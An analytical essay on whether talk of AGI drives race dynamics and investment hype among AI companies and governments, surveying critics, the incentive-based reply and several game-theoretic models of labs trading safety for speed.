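# Does Talk of AGI Fuel Arms-Race Thinking and Investment Hype?

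## The claim, the reply and how to test them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds humans across most cognitive tasks. The physicist Mark Gubrud was among the first to use the term, in a 1997 article about systems that would "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", as Goldman (2025) recounts in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift*. The computer scientists Ben Goertzel, Shane Legg and Peter Voss popularised it in the early 2000s. The word "general" distinguished AGI from the "narrow" AI common at the time, in which each program did one job, such as reading zip codes or catching credit-card fraud. The label moved from research into business in the 2010s. Legg co-founded DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, and OpenAI started in late 2015 with the mission of developing AGI for the benefit of all. In January 2025, OpenAI's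 chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI.

AGI has no agreed definition. OpenAI's charter describes autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Google DeepMind defines it by ability rather than jobs, as AI at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks. The AI researcher François Chollet focuses on how efficiently a system picks up skills outside its training data. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who collected these and other definitions in 2026, calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. The term gave a usable direction when AGI was far off, but today's systems fall within that range of ideas, so serious people have announced AGI's arrival three times since April 2025 while others still put it a decade off. Superintelligence, a related term, means AI far beyond the best humans in most domains,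 and it may follow soon after AGI, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026).

Critics say talk of AGI leads companies and governments to believe that whoever builds it first wins everything, and leads investors to expect too much. Others reply that money, rivalry and improving technology drive both the race and the investment boom, so dropping the term would change little.

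### How a word could start a race

The critics first argue that the phrase "when we get AGI" implies a date on which somebody crosses a threshold. Toner notes that one of the term's main uses is to predict such a phase change between the world now and the world after AGI. Kapoor and Narayanan (2025), in *AGI is not a milestone*, trace the intuition to the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project's success was unmistakable and changed the world order. They think AGI will be less visible and less sudden.

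The argument's next step is that crossing the threshold produces a winner, which most technologies never did. Scott Alexander observes in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* that Thomas Edison got rich from electricity, but the balance of power did not change and every developed country now has electricity. In his view, AI has a single critical point only if, past some level, a system improves itself so fast that a rival six months behind can never catch up. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals for a long time.

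This thinking can easily lead to haste and large bets. In a winner-take-all contest, the first to finish gets nearly the whole prize, so delaying a month for a safety check might mean losing it. By the same reasoning, a company with a one per cent chance of winning a $10 trillion prize is worth $100 billion to investors on paper, whatever it earns this year.

Race framing and finish-line belief are easy to confuse. Race framing means describing AI development as a contest that one company or country must win. Finish-line belief means thinking that there is one identifiable point at which somebody wins it. A minister can talk loosely about a race for years without believing in a finish line. Someone can also use the word AGI without either idea. Goldman reports that for some insiders, being "AGI-pilled" just means expecting models to keep improving. Each step of the argument therefore needs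 its own evidence.

In the charge about investment, hype means claims that raise expectations above what the evidence available at the time supports. Whether a forecast was hype therefore depends on the evidence when it was made, not on whether it came true.

An early version of the race argument does not depend on the word AGI. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) discussed race rhetoric in military settings and beyond. They treated the race narrative and an actual race as separate sources of risk, which could lead to corner-cutting on safety and governance and make conflict more likely. They also looked for other ways to frame AI development that would encourage collaboration. But they conceded a good part of the opposing case when they wrote that the rhetoric reflected "real shifts in strategy", as industry groups competed for scarce researchers and China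 announced its ambition to lead.

A 2019 commentary from the think tank CNAS argued that the real danger for each country was that the perception of a race would push everyone to deploy unsafe systems, not that the country would fall behind. On this argument, the belief in a race is self-fulfilling, because it becomes true when people act on it.

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, go after the word itself, though their worry is how researchers choose goals and not how states compete. The sixteen authors describe six "traps" that they think AGI talk makes worse. Five of them, briefly:

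- *Illusion of Consensus*: a shared term hides the fact that people are pursuing different things.
- *Supercharging Bad Science*: vague concepts lead to claims that no experiment could refute.
- *Presuming Value-Neutrality*: researchers present political and ethical choices as purely technical ones.
- *Generality Debt*: developers lean on a tool's supposed generality to put off deciding what it is for.
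- *Normalized Exclusion*: affected communities and other disciplines get no say in the goals.

The remaining trap, Goal Lottery, bears most directly on the dispute. A goal lottery occurs when incentives, circumstances or luck lead people to adopt a goal that lacks sufficient scientific, engineering or societal merit. A precedent for the idea is the "hardware lottery", computer scientist Sara Hooker's argument that deep learning revived in the 2010s because chips that suited it had become widely available. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give OpenAI's definition of AGI as an example. It measures success by economic value, which a company has obvious reasons to favor, but which reduces complex scientific and social questions to money. They also cite reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to count AGI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits.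 Another example is the pursuit of top scores on popular benchmarks, which helps researchers win funding and advance their careers even though leaked test data and overfitting make the scores a poor guide to real use. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues see the same dynamic in the decades when the field neglected neural networks and industry invested in expert systems, programs that follow hand-coded rules.

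This trap also gives critics a reply to the authors' argument. If money and luck made AGI the field's goal, then the word is popular partly because of existing incentives. The authors do not deny this; they claim only that AGI talk aggravates problems that already exist. They also consider keeping the goal and defining it better, and they admit that they cannot rule out that this would work. They answer that the word's cultural associations would survive any definition, so interested parties could still project utopia or doom onto AGI in support of "their calls for more power and resources". That is plausible, but the authors argue from examples and do not compare fields or laboratories that adopted the goal with similar ones that did not.

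The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large technology companies, makes the case most bluntly. AGI, it writes, "has become the argument to end all other arguments", a milestone so abstract and absolute that it takes priority over every other means and end. Its example is Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, who dismissed concerns about the climate impact of data centres by saying that people are not set up to solve climate change and AGI has a better chance. AI Now describes two effects of such talk. It makes the race look inevitable, because if one company does not build AGI another will, and this gives governments an excuse not to act. It also sustains investment in computing infrastructure by making AGI seem always about to arrive. AI Now also blames people who warn of catastrophe, arguing that by portraying AI as all-powerful they reinforce the idea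 that the United States must keep it from China.

AI Now compares the companies' promises with the money and the policy, and infers that the promises helped to produce both. One case in its own historical account fits this inference poorly. In the 1980s the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, a programme for broad advances in AI. It wanted new military capabilities and business opportunities, and it feared Japanese domination. AI Now points out that this happened before the term AGI was fashionable. Fear of a foreign rival and grand promises about AI were enough to secure public money without the term.

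### The incentive reply

No author appears to have set out the reply in full. Different people have given parts of it while mostly arguing about something else, and some of these people are hostile to the companies.

On capability, Altman told CNBC in August 2025 that AGI was "not a super useful term" and that what mattered was the continuing growth in what models can do, in an interview that Newsio (2025) reproduced. On money, *‘It’s missing something’* (2025), a newspaper article from the same month, reports that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue had reached $13 billion, up from $10 billion earlier that summer, with no universally accepted AGI in sight. In the same article, Matt Murphy, a partner at the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, said the race would go on for years while the definition kept changing. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute and a critic of OpenAI,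 shares the factual premise. He told Goldman that Altman was backing away from the word to avoid regulation while continuing to build increasingly powerful models.

There is more literature on rivalry. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists what a company gains by being first: market share, the best talent and data, and the power to set industry standards. It cites Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, the critics of race rhetoric, for this list. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) gives four reasons why work on AGI continues: feasibility, scientific progress, profit and competition. Vocabulary is not among them. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), an earlier research agenda, attributes unsafe races to competitive incentives and proposes changing those incentives.

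The reply is that the race would continue even if every company deleted the term from its documents tonight. Customers would still pay more for the better model, and good engineers would still go where the large computers are. More data and computing power would still improve performance, so each company would still know what to do with another billion dollars. Defence ministries would still want whatever their rivals might have. A company that slowed down alone would lose customers and staff without slowing anyone else. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both held back. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out this structure as the view of those who favour racing, before disputing it. If the payoffs do have this structure, dropping the term would not change them.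 The reply can also explain why executives talk about AGI. The promise helps them raise money and recruit, and they will drop the word when it stops helping.

That is a strong case against the word as the main cause, but it is weaker than it looks against belief. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), a standard source for the view that competition drives the race, describes the racers as nations and corporations "who feel they must rapidly build and deploy AIs" to survive. The competition item in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* likewise begins with the "belief" that a less scrupulous competitor will build AGI if we do not. A company can measure lost market share, but the incentive to race at any cost rests on a prediction that whoever comes second will be ruined.

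### Word, belief and payoffs

Katja Grace, an AI researcher who has long argued against the arms-race analogy, distinguishes how groups behave from what their incentives are. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, on her blog worldspiritsockpuppet, she imagines chess champions playing furiously at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. They are playing chess, but the event is not a chess tournament, and they are making a mistake. Similarly, the fact that many groups are building AI very fast does not show that doing so serves even their own selfish interests. In TIME, she listed some of the factors that determine whether it does, including how much safety a slower pace adds, whether coming second means a small loss or a disaster, and how others respond when one side speeds up.

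That leaves three possible causes for the race and the boom: the word "AGI", the belief in a finish line, and the payoffs that companies and countries actually face. Each calls for a different remedy. If the word is the cause, Toner's advice to name concrete milestones, such as fully automated AI research, helps. If the belief is the cause, it helps to find out whether leads in AI last. If the payoffs are the cause, only regulation, agreements or changed markets will do much.

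If the word were the main cause, changing the vocabulary alone should change behaviour. Two groups of people with the same forecasts, one reading about "AGI" and the other about "AI that can do most office work", should differ in how much haste they support. A company that dropped the term should find it harder to raise money, even if its forecasts stayed the same. Races should also have been rare before the term spread, but the Strategic Computing Initiative is one piece of evidence against that.

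If belief in a finish line were the main cause of the race, behaviour would depend on what people expect from the threshold, whatever they call it. Goldman notes that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, dislikes the term AGI and speaks of "powerful AI". Yet he has written of "robust military superiority", which *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* treats as closely related to decisive strategic advantage, and Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* finds in his and Altman's early writings a deep conviction that AI is winner-take-all. So people can hold the belief without using the word. A critic could fairly answer that "powerful AI" is another name for a threshold, and that any such name will do the damage. On this hypothesis, news that rivals catch up within months should cool the race, since it suggests that a lead does not last. Governments should also favour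 reaching the frontier over the slower work of getting hospitals and factories to use AI. The hypothesis also fits O'Shaughnessy's (2023) fear, in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, that belief in imminent superintelligence could tilt decisions on chip restrictions against China towards extreme options.

Under the payoff hypothesis, spending should track revenue and the measurable losses from falling behind. Firms whose leaders dismiss AGI should build about as fast as firms with similar customers whose leaders believe in it. Renaming the goal would not change spending, nor would convincing everyone that the race has no finish line. Companies would keep competing for market share, as they do in industries where nobody expects one permanent winner.

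The causes also affect one another, so any neat division of blame is suspect. If one government speeds up because it believes the race has a finish line, its rival has more reason to speed up too, and falling behind really does become worse. Belief has then changed the payoffs, and payoffs in turn shape vocabulary, as the Goal Lottery suggests. Researchers can instead test what happens when belief, payoffs or vocabulary changes and the other two stay the same.

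This is why a chart of AGI talk rising alongside AI spending cannot show whether the talk drives the spending. Let *P* be how fast people believe AI is progressing, *T* the amount of AGI talk and *S* spending. Suppose that *T* = *aP* + *u* and *S* = *bP* + *v*, where *a* and *b* are positive and *u* and *v* are unrelated noise. Talk has no effect on spending in this model, but the covariance of the two is *ab* times the variance of *P*, which is positive, so they tend to rise and fall together. An analyst would like to hold *P* fixed, but the main public sign of what executives believe about progress is what they say, which is *T* again. Timing does not resolve the problem, because a speech takes hours and a data centre takes years, so talk would tend to come first even if both had the same cause. Spending plans may also cause the talk, since a company that needs to raise tens of billions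 of dollars has a strong incentive to talk about AGI.

Better evidence comes from experiments that vary the wording at random, and from cases where a label changed while expectations did not. In the summer of 2025, several technology leaders cooled on the term "AGI", but expectations fell at the same time. Goldman links the change in wording to doubts about the pace of progress, increased by the disappointing launch of OpenAI's GPT-5 that August. If investment had then dropped, nobody could have said whether wording or expectations were responsible. Continued growth in investment, however, would count against the word as the main cause.

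## What models of technology races predict

In a formal model, a researcher can change one cause of a race and hold everything else fixed, which is impossible with historical cases. Most models of AI races come from game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. The modeller specifies who is competing, what they can do and how much each outcome is worth to them, then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. None of the models below has the word "AGI" as a variable, but nearly all of them have a variable for the advantage of arriving first. The players' figures for that advantage can be measurements or guesses.

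### Skimping on safety to stay ahead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the model that later work cites most often. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

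A team receives 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. Armstrong and colleagues call *e* "enmity". At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it regards a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, interpret the values in between as proportions, so at *e* = 0.4 a team regards a rival's win as 40 per cent as bad as a disaster. They add that *e* may be low simply because arriving first is not much of an advantage. The name "enmity" is therefore a little misleading, since a team with no ill will towards anybody still has a high *e* if it thinks second place is worth nothing.

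Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader picks a safety level *s*. The follower can accept defeat, which is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, because it gets 1 − *e* whenever the leader's AI turns out safe. Or it can win by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which cancels the leader's advantage. Winning that way is worth almost *s* − Δ. The follower therefore holds back as long as

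(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

A win is worth exactly *s* to the leader, so it wants the highest safety level that does not tempt the follower. That level is min(1, Δ/*e*), and it matches the published equation, in which the leader's safety is Δ/*e* when this is below 1 and is 1 otherwise. For a lead of 0.2, the results are:

| Enmity *e* | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster |
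|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 1 | none |

The rows differ only in how the teams view coming second; the teams, the technology and the lead are the same in each. That view still affects the risk when the lead varies at random. For two teams with capabilities anywhere between 0 and 1, the paper's formula gives an average risk of 67 per cent at *e* = 1 and 42 per cent at *e* = 0.5.

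Winner-take-all talk, such as telling a company that nobody remembers who came second, is in effect a claim that *e* is close to 1. If the company already believed that, or does not believe the speaker, its safety level stays the same. In this model, then, talk affects safety only if it changes beliefs about *e* or one of the other quantities, such as the lead, Δ. At *e* = 1, a team that hears a rival is right behind and lowers its estimate of its lead from 0.2 to 0.1 will accept a 90 per cent risk instead of 80 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that even accurate information of this sort does harm. With two teams at *e* = 1, the risk is 50 per cent if neither knows anyone's capability, including its own, but averages 67 per cent if both know everything.

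The paper gives every team the same *e*, so it does not draw a further consequence of its derivation. The follower's temptation limits the leader's safety, so the *e* in Δ/*e* is the follower's. Even a leading laboratory that is sure there will be room for several winners has to cut its precautions if it thinks the laboratory behind it believes in winner-take-all, which is the simplest form of the self-fulfilling prophecy.

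Expectations about the rival also matter because the equation describes only the safest possible outcome, and worse ones are possible if the two teams choose at the same moment. At *e* = 0.4, a leader who expects the follower to abandon all precautions must cut its own to 0.2 to stay ahead, and neither team can then do better by changing course alone. This would be an odd choice for the follower, since it would be certain to cause a disaster if it won, but people who talk about reckless rivals are often describing a team much like that.

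A contract can also change *e*, without changing what firms believe about the size of the prize. Bova and colleagues add a "windfall clause", in which firms promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profit from AI. Suppose every firm pledges half of the prize to causes that all the firms value as highly as their own profits, which is a generous assumption. Then *e* falls from 0.4 to 0.2, and the disaster risk in the example drops from 50 per cent to zero.

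### When restraint pays

Armstrong and colleagues assume a race and ask how much risk the teams will take. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the think tank RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) ask whether two countries would speed up at all. Each country chooses between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The first to develop AGI receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance of being first drops to *x*, which is below one half. Acceleration by either country lowers both countries' payoffs by *c*, which accounts for dangers such as misuse, loss of control and war between great powers.

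Some made-up numbers show how the game works. Let *x* be one quarter, *B* be 2 and *c* be 2, and compare a modest prize for arriving first (*A* = 6) with a large one (*A* = 18). The game is symmetric, so the table lists only one country's payoffs. Each cell shows its payoff with the modest prize, then with the large one.

| Own choice | Rival stays at baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4 or 10 | 1 or 4 |
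| Accelerate | 3 or 12 | 2 or 8 |

With the modest prize, a country does best to restrain itself if its rival does (4 rather than 3) and to accelerate if its rival does (2 rather than 1). This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt or a coordination game, in which each side restrains itself if it is confident that the other will. With the large prize, a country does better by accelerating whether its rival restrains itself (12 rather than 10) or accelerates (8 rather than 4). This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both countries accelerate and get 8 each, though they would have got 10 each if both had restrained themselves. The game changes from the first kind to the second when (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) equals *c*, which is the point where the extra prize a country can expect from accelerating alone equals the extra danger. In the example this happens at *A* = 10.

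The countries act on what they believe the prize is worth, and they may be wrong. If the prize is really 6 but both countries think it is 18, they accelerate and end up with 2 each, when restraint would have given them 4 each. If only one country overestimates the prize, it still accelerates, and its better-informed rival, if it notices, does best to follow. Underestimating the prize does much less harm. Two countries that underestimate a large prize and trust each other hold back, and do better than if they had known its real value. So exaggerating the value of arriving first can start a race that the real payoffs would not have made necessary.

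Abraham and colleagues do not analyse such mistakes. They assume that the two countries see the benefits and risks in the same way, and leave differing perceptions for later work. They also define AGI as a discontinuous change from existing AI and assume that exactly one country will develop it. Because they assume a finish line and a single winner, their report cannot be evidence that either exists. They acknowledge that the strategies would change if coming second had its own advantages.

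In a longer version of the game, the countries invest round after round, and AGI fails to arrive in any given round with probability *p*. Mutual restraint is then stable if

((1 − *p*)/*p*) × ((0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*) < *C* − *F*,

where *C* is what a country earns per round from ordinary AI while both hold back, and *F* is what it earns by accelerating alone. With the large prize above, the second bracket equals 2. If AGI has an even chance of arriving in the next round, *C* must exceed *F* by more than 2. If the chance is one in ten, a margin of about 0.22 is enough. The prize is the same in both cases. Hence a belief that AGI is imminent can undermine restraint even if nobody changes their mind about how much it is worth, which gives some support to AI Now's complaint about a technology that always seems about to arrive.

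### The objection that the race is not a prisoner's dilemma

In August 2026 an essay on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, attacked the analogy. It criticised people who argue that treaties on superintelligence cannot work, including Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote in 2024 that being months behind on AGI could mean being behind for good. It also criticised the commentator Hunter Ash, who argued that deterrence fails unless the probability of doom is well above 50 per cent.

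The essay's model has two sides that can each build superintelligence or pause. If both pause, both get 0. A side that builds and keeps control gets *W*, and its rival gets a negative payoff *L*. If the winner loses control, both get *D*, which is worse than *L*. Let *q* be the probability of losing control. Building alone is then worth (1 − *q*)*W* + *qD*, and it beats a mutual pause only if this is above zero. The threshold is *q* = 10 per cent if losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. Ash's 50 per cent is correct only if losing control is exactly as bad as winning is good. Below the threshold the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Above it the game is a stag hunt, in which an agreement to pause can hold once each side is sure the other will pause.

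The essay shows only that the race is not a prisoner's dilemma for players who think doom is likely enough and bad enough, which is a weaker claim than its title. Its evidence that the relevant people think this comes from public statements, including probabilities of at least 10 per cent from Dario Amodei and Elon Musk. One commenter doubted the ratio of 9 to 1 because an ageing decision-maker might see superintelligence as the difference between dying and living almost forever. Such a person would value winning much more, so the threshold would be higher.

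*L* does not appear in the threshold, so the essay rightly concludes that the fear of losing can never turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. But that fear does raise the amount of trust the players need. If *W* = 1, *D* = −9, *q* = 20 per cent and losing is as bad as winning is good (*L* = −1), a side should pause when it thinks its rival is at least 44 per cent likely to pause. If it believes that losing would be five times worse (*L* = −5), that figure rises to 71 per cent. Telling the players that the loser will be ruined forever therefore makes a mutual pause harder to reach, even though it does not change the type of game.

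The essay and the RAND report agree that the balance of prize and danger determines which game the players are in. They disagree about whether the fear of losing also matters. In RAND's condition it does, because a worse second place (a lower *B*) pushes the countries into a prisoner's dilemma. They disagree because they define restraint differently. In the essay, two sides that hold back build nothing, so nobody loses. In RAND's game, countries that hold back still develop AGI, only more carefully, and one of them will come second. Talk of a single winner is therefore a bigger obstacle to an agreement to slow down than to an agreement to stop.

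Warning people about catastrophe does not necessarily slow the race, although it is commonly thought to. In the right-hand column of the table above, the danger *c* makes no difference to the choice, because the country suffers it either way once its rival has accelerated. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) bases its model on this cancellation. In this model, nations that compare only being first with being second ignore a catastrophe that would hit them equally in both positions, and they may deploy early even though they expect to be worse off as a result. Warnings can slow a race only among players who think that others might stop. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, is more hopeful about the United States and China. He starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which each sabotages the other, makes it worse with "wonder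 weapons" and pre-emptive strikes, and then finds that adding cumulative existential risks could create conditions for cooperation.

### How much of the danger comes from the contest

The models discussed so far use an arbitrary value for the prize. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to estimate how much the prize contributes to the speed and danger of a realistic race. His model covers the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three frontier labs each choose what share of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. Going faster leaves less time for safety research to accumulate, and a catastrophe at any lab ruins all three.

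Labs that choose for themselves put 50 per cent of their computing power into this research and get through the period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. If a common rule sets the same share for every lab to maximise their combined value, the period takes 69 months and the risk is 6 per cent.

Two forces push the racing labs away from the common rule. One is the contest, since an earlier arrival improves a lab's odds of winning the commercial prize. The other is what Gan calls the hazard externality, which means that each lab counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates, because the other two bear the rest. He expresses both as a hurdle, the reduction in total hazard that persuades a lab to accept one more month of delay. Under a common rule the hurdle is just the monthly discount rate *r*. For a racing lab it is

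*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*,

where *N* is the number of labs, *π* is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain, and *κ* measures how much a head start helps. With three labs, *r* = 0.25 per cent, *π* = 0.5 and *κ* = 0.075, the racing hurdle is about 8.3 per cent a month, 33 times the hurdle under the common rule. Gan then removes the forces one at a time:

| Forces at work | Computing power for research | Risk of catastrophe |
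|---|---|---|
| Contest and hazard externality | 50% | 75% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.33% | 12% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | 33% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.06% | 6% |

Removing the contest first cuts the risk from 75 to 12 per cent, so the contest seems to explain 91 per cent of the gap between racing and the common rule. Removing the hazard externality first cuts the risk to 33 per cent, which leaves the contest to explain only 39 per cent of the gap. The average of the two shares is 65 per cent. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that ignores two thirds of the danger it causes gives every private benefit of speed, including the prize, three times the weight relative to that danger. Removing either force therefore makes the other much weaker, and none of these percentages is the contest's true share.

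The 18 months and the 75 per cent are judgments taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing labs devote half of their computing power to research, then set *κ*, the strength of the contest, to the value that makes them do so. The 18 months is therefore an input, and only the 69 is a result. Gan acknowledges this and describes the numbers as a scenario. When he lowers the risk at full speed to 25 per cent, the contest explains 69 per cent of the gap if it goes first, 20 per cent if it goes second and 44 per cent on average.

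If the risk at full speed is below about 12 per cent, impatience and the hazard externality are enough to push the labs past the assumed speed, even without the contest. Surveys of AI researchers report median risks of 5 to 10 per cent, although Gan argues that the figure for his model should be higher, because it presupposes a full-speed takeoff. On these assumptions, a lab whose leaders think the danger is small would reach at least the assumed speed even if being first brought no special reward, which supports the incentive reply.

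The fitted contest is also far from winner-take-all. A lab a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 per cent chance of winning the prize, compared with one third if all three are level. In the baseline scenario, an ordinary commercial advantage of this size is enough to make the labs race at full speed, even if none of them believes the race has a finish line. But the result is sensitive to how decisive the labs think a head start is. If they thought it half as decisive, the period would last 29 months and the risk would be 49 per cent, compared with under 15 months and 81 per cent if they thought it twice as decisive. Claims about first-mover advantage could therefore matter a good deal even among companies that would race without them.

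In the model, a company that slows down alone also slows its rivals, contrary to the claim that it slows nobody else. When one lab adopts the common-rule pace, the other two cut their research from 50 to 35 per cent of computing power, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 per cent. This reduction is about a quarter of what the same rule achieves when it binds everyone, so lone restraint is weak but not useless. An accord on safety controls that leaves speed to each company, like the White House's of September 2026, does not slow the modelled race. Immediate publication of every capability finding does, because no lab can then get ahead, and all of them slow to the pace of the common rule. Real publication is slower and less complete than the model assumes.

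Companies that race at an expected loss are not necessarily victims of hype, according to *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026). In the paper's model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Above a critical market size, they race without misjudging the prize, even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Splitting the industry into more firms makes things worse, because it moves resources from safety to speed.

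### When expectations settle the outcome

Payoffs determine the outcome of a prisoner's dilemma but not of an assurance game. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) work out where the boundaries between these two games lie when firms can keep adjusting their speed. In their model, two firms each choose a speed from zero to one, while safety advances at a constant speed *g*, which is less than one. Whenever the more advanced firm's capability is above the safety threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate *α* and shrinks with its rival's at rate *β*, where *α* is larger than *β*.

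Racing means going at full speed forever. Pacing means, roughly, that the leader waits for safety and its rival to catch up, after which both advance in step with safety. Which of these is an equilibrium depends on the effective hazard, a single number that sums up how dangerous a race from the safety threshold would be:

- below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not;
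- from there up to (1 − *g*)*α*, racing and pacing are both equilibria;
- above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and safety advancing at half of full speed, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, both firms would be better off pacing, but a firm that expects the other to race regardless does best by racing too. In an example with these numbers, a leader that races from the start earns 0.3448 per unit of its starting profit, slightly more than the 0.3396 it would earn by slowing down until the racing rival draws level and then speeding up again.

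In this middle region, firms with the same profits and risks can end up either racing or pacing, depending on what they expect of each other. Race framing could encourage racing here without exaggerating the prize, since a company that hears every day that its rivals will never slow down has a reason to expect the racing outcome. The incentive reply in its usual form doesn't rebut this, because the incentives fit both outcomes. The width of the region is (1 − *g*)*β*, so expectations can matter under a wider range of conditions when a rival's progress hurts a firm more. Faster safety research and more patient firms both favour pacing.

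Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. If firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, a firm that cheats can build up a lead before anyone reacts. In part of the middle region, pacing then survives only if the delay is short enough. *Racing to Ruin*, a companion paper (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), adds the possibility that a rival is a "crazy type" that never stops. Each firm is unsure whether the other is this type and sees its moves imperfectly. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When it is intermediate, stopping at once and racing to ruin are both equilibria. When it is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Calling a competitor unstoppable lowers this trust, so two rational firms could race to ruin because each had heard that the other would never stop.

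### Known payoffs and guessed ones

The models support the incentive reply most strongly where companies can observe the payoffs, such as lost market share. In Gan's scenario, a moderate commercial advantage is enough to keep everyone at full speed when the danger falls mostly on others.

But nobody has ever come second in a race to AGI, so *e* in the first model, *A* − *B* in RAND's and *L* in the LessWrong essay are guesses, and so are the probabilities of disaster. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) assigns a value of 1 to a safe win and 1 − *W* to a safe loss, where *W* can lie anywhere from 0, which makes losing safely as good as winning, to 1, which makes it worth nothing. Finding out whether arriving first would bring dominance takes evidence about AI progress, which game theory cannot supply. Until the question is settled, players have to get their figures from other sources, such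 as speeches and strategy papers.

Even then, talk does not always make a difference. In the RAND example, raising the believed prize from 6 to 9 leaves an assurance game in place, but raising it from 9 to 11 turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma. In the Armstrong model, a leader whose advantage is larger than *e* takes full precautions however people describe the race. Talk has the most influence on players who are already close to a boundary, and nobody knows how close the real competitors are.

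We can learn little from these models about the effect of the word "AGI" itself. In all of them, the modellers assumed that two players with the same beliefs behave identically whatever vocabulary they use, so that behaviour is not evidence that vocabulary is harmless. The models also can't establish that hearing about "the race to AGI" raises anybody's estimate of *e*, or that real officials and executives would respond to a higher estimate as these players do, so both claims need to be tested in experiments with people.

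## Whether AI progress has a finish line

If one threshold decided the contest, people who talk of a race would simply be describing it. In a footnote to *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a race has a clearly defined goal state, which is why there is no GDP race. The only candidate they see for AI is a decisive strategic advantage. Without such an advantage, coming second is still a loss, but the winner can't dominate everyone else and the others may catch up in time.

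A finish line therefore requires more than very capable AI. The leader must also stay ahead long enough to turn its lead into power over its rivals. Companies and governments can plan around the line only if they can tell where it is.

### Milestones without a winner

In *AGI is not a milestone*, Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that anyone could plan around the arrival of AGI. They separate what a system can do from its effects on the world. A general-purpose technology raises output only after firms have built products around it and reorganised their work. They think this takes decades and that a laboratory's announcement does not shorten it. A business or a ministry would therefore learn little about what to do next from hearing that a company had reached AGI. Anyone who defines AGI by its economic effects could date its arrival only in retrospect.

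AI has since become capable enough to make the argument somewhat harder to defend. The best models now finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person more than a working day, and they do a growing share of the work of building their successors. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model that newer ones have overtaken, succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person about 12 hours. *Open-weight models*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, records that scores on a test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly rose from 28 to 80 per cent in ten months. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn against judging all models by one set of benchmarks, because every benchmark belongs to a particular era. Models have repeatedly outgrown the tests of their era,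 and no company has secured a final victory by passing them first.

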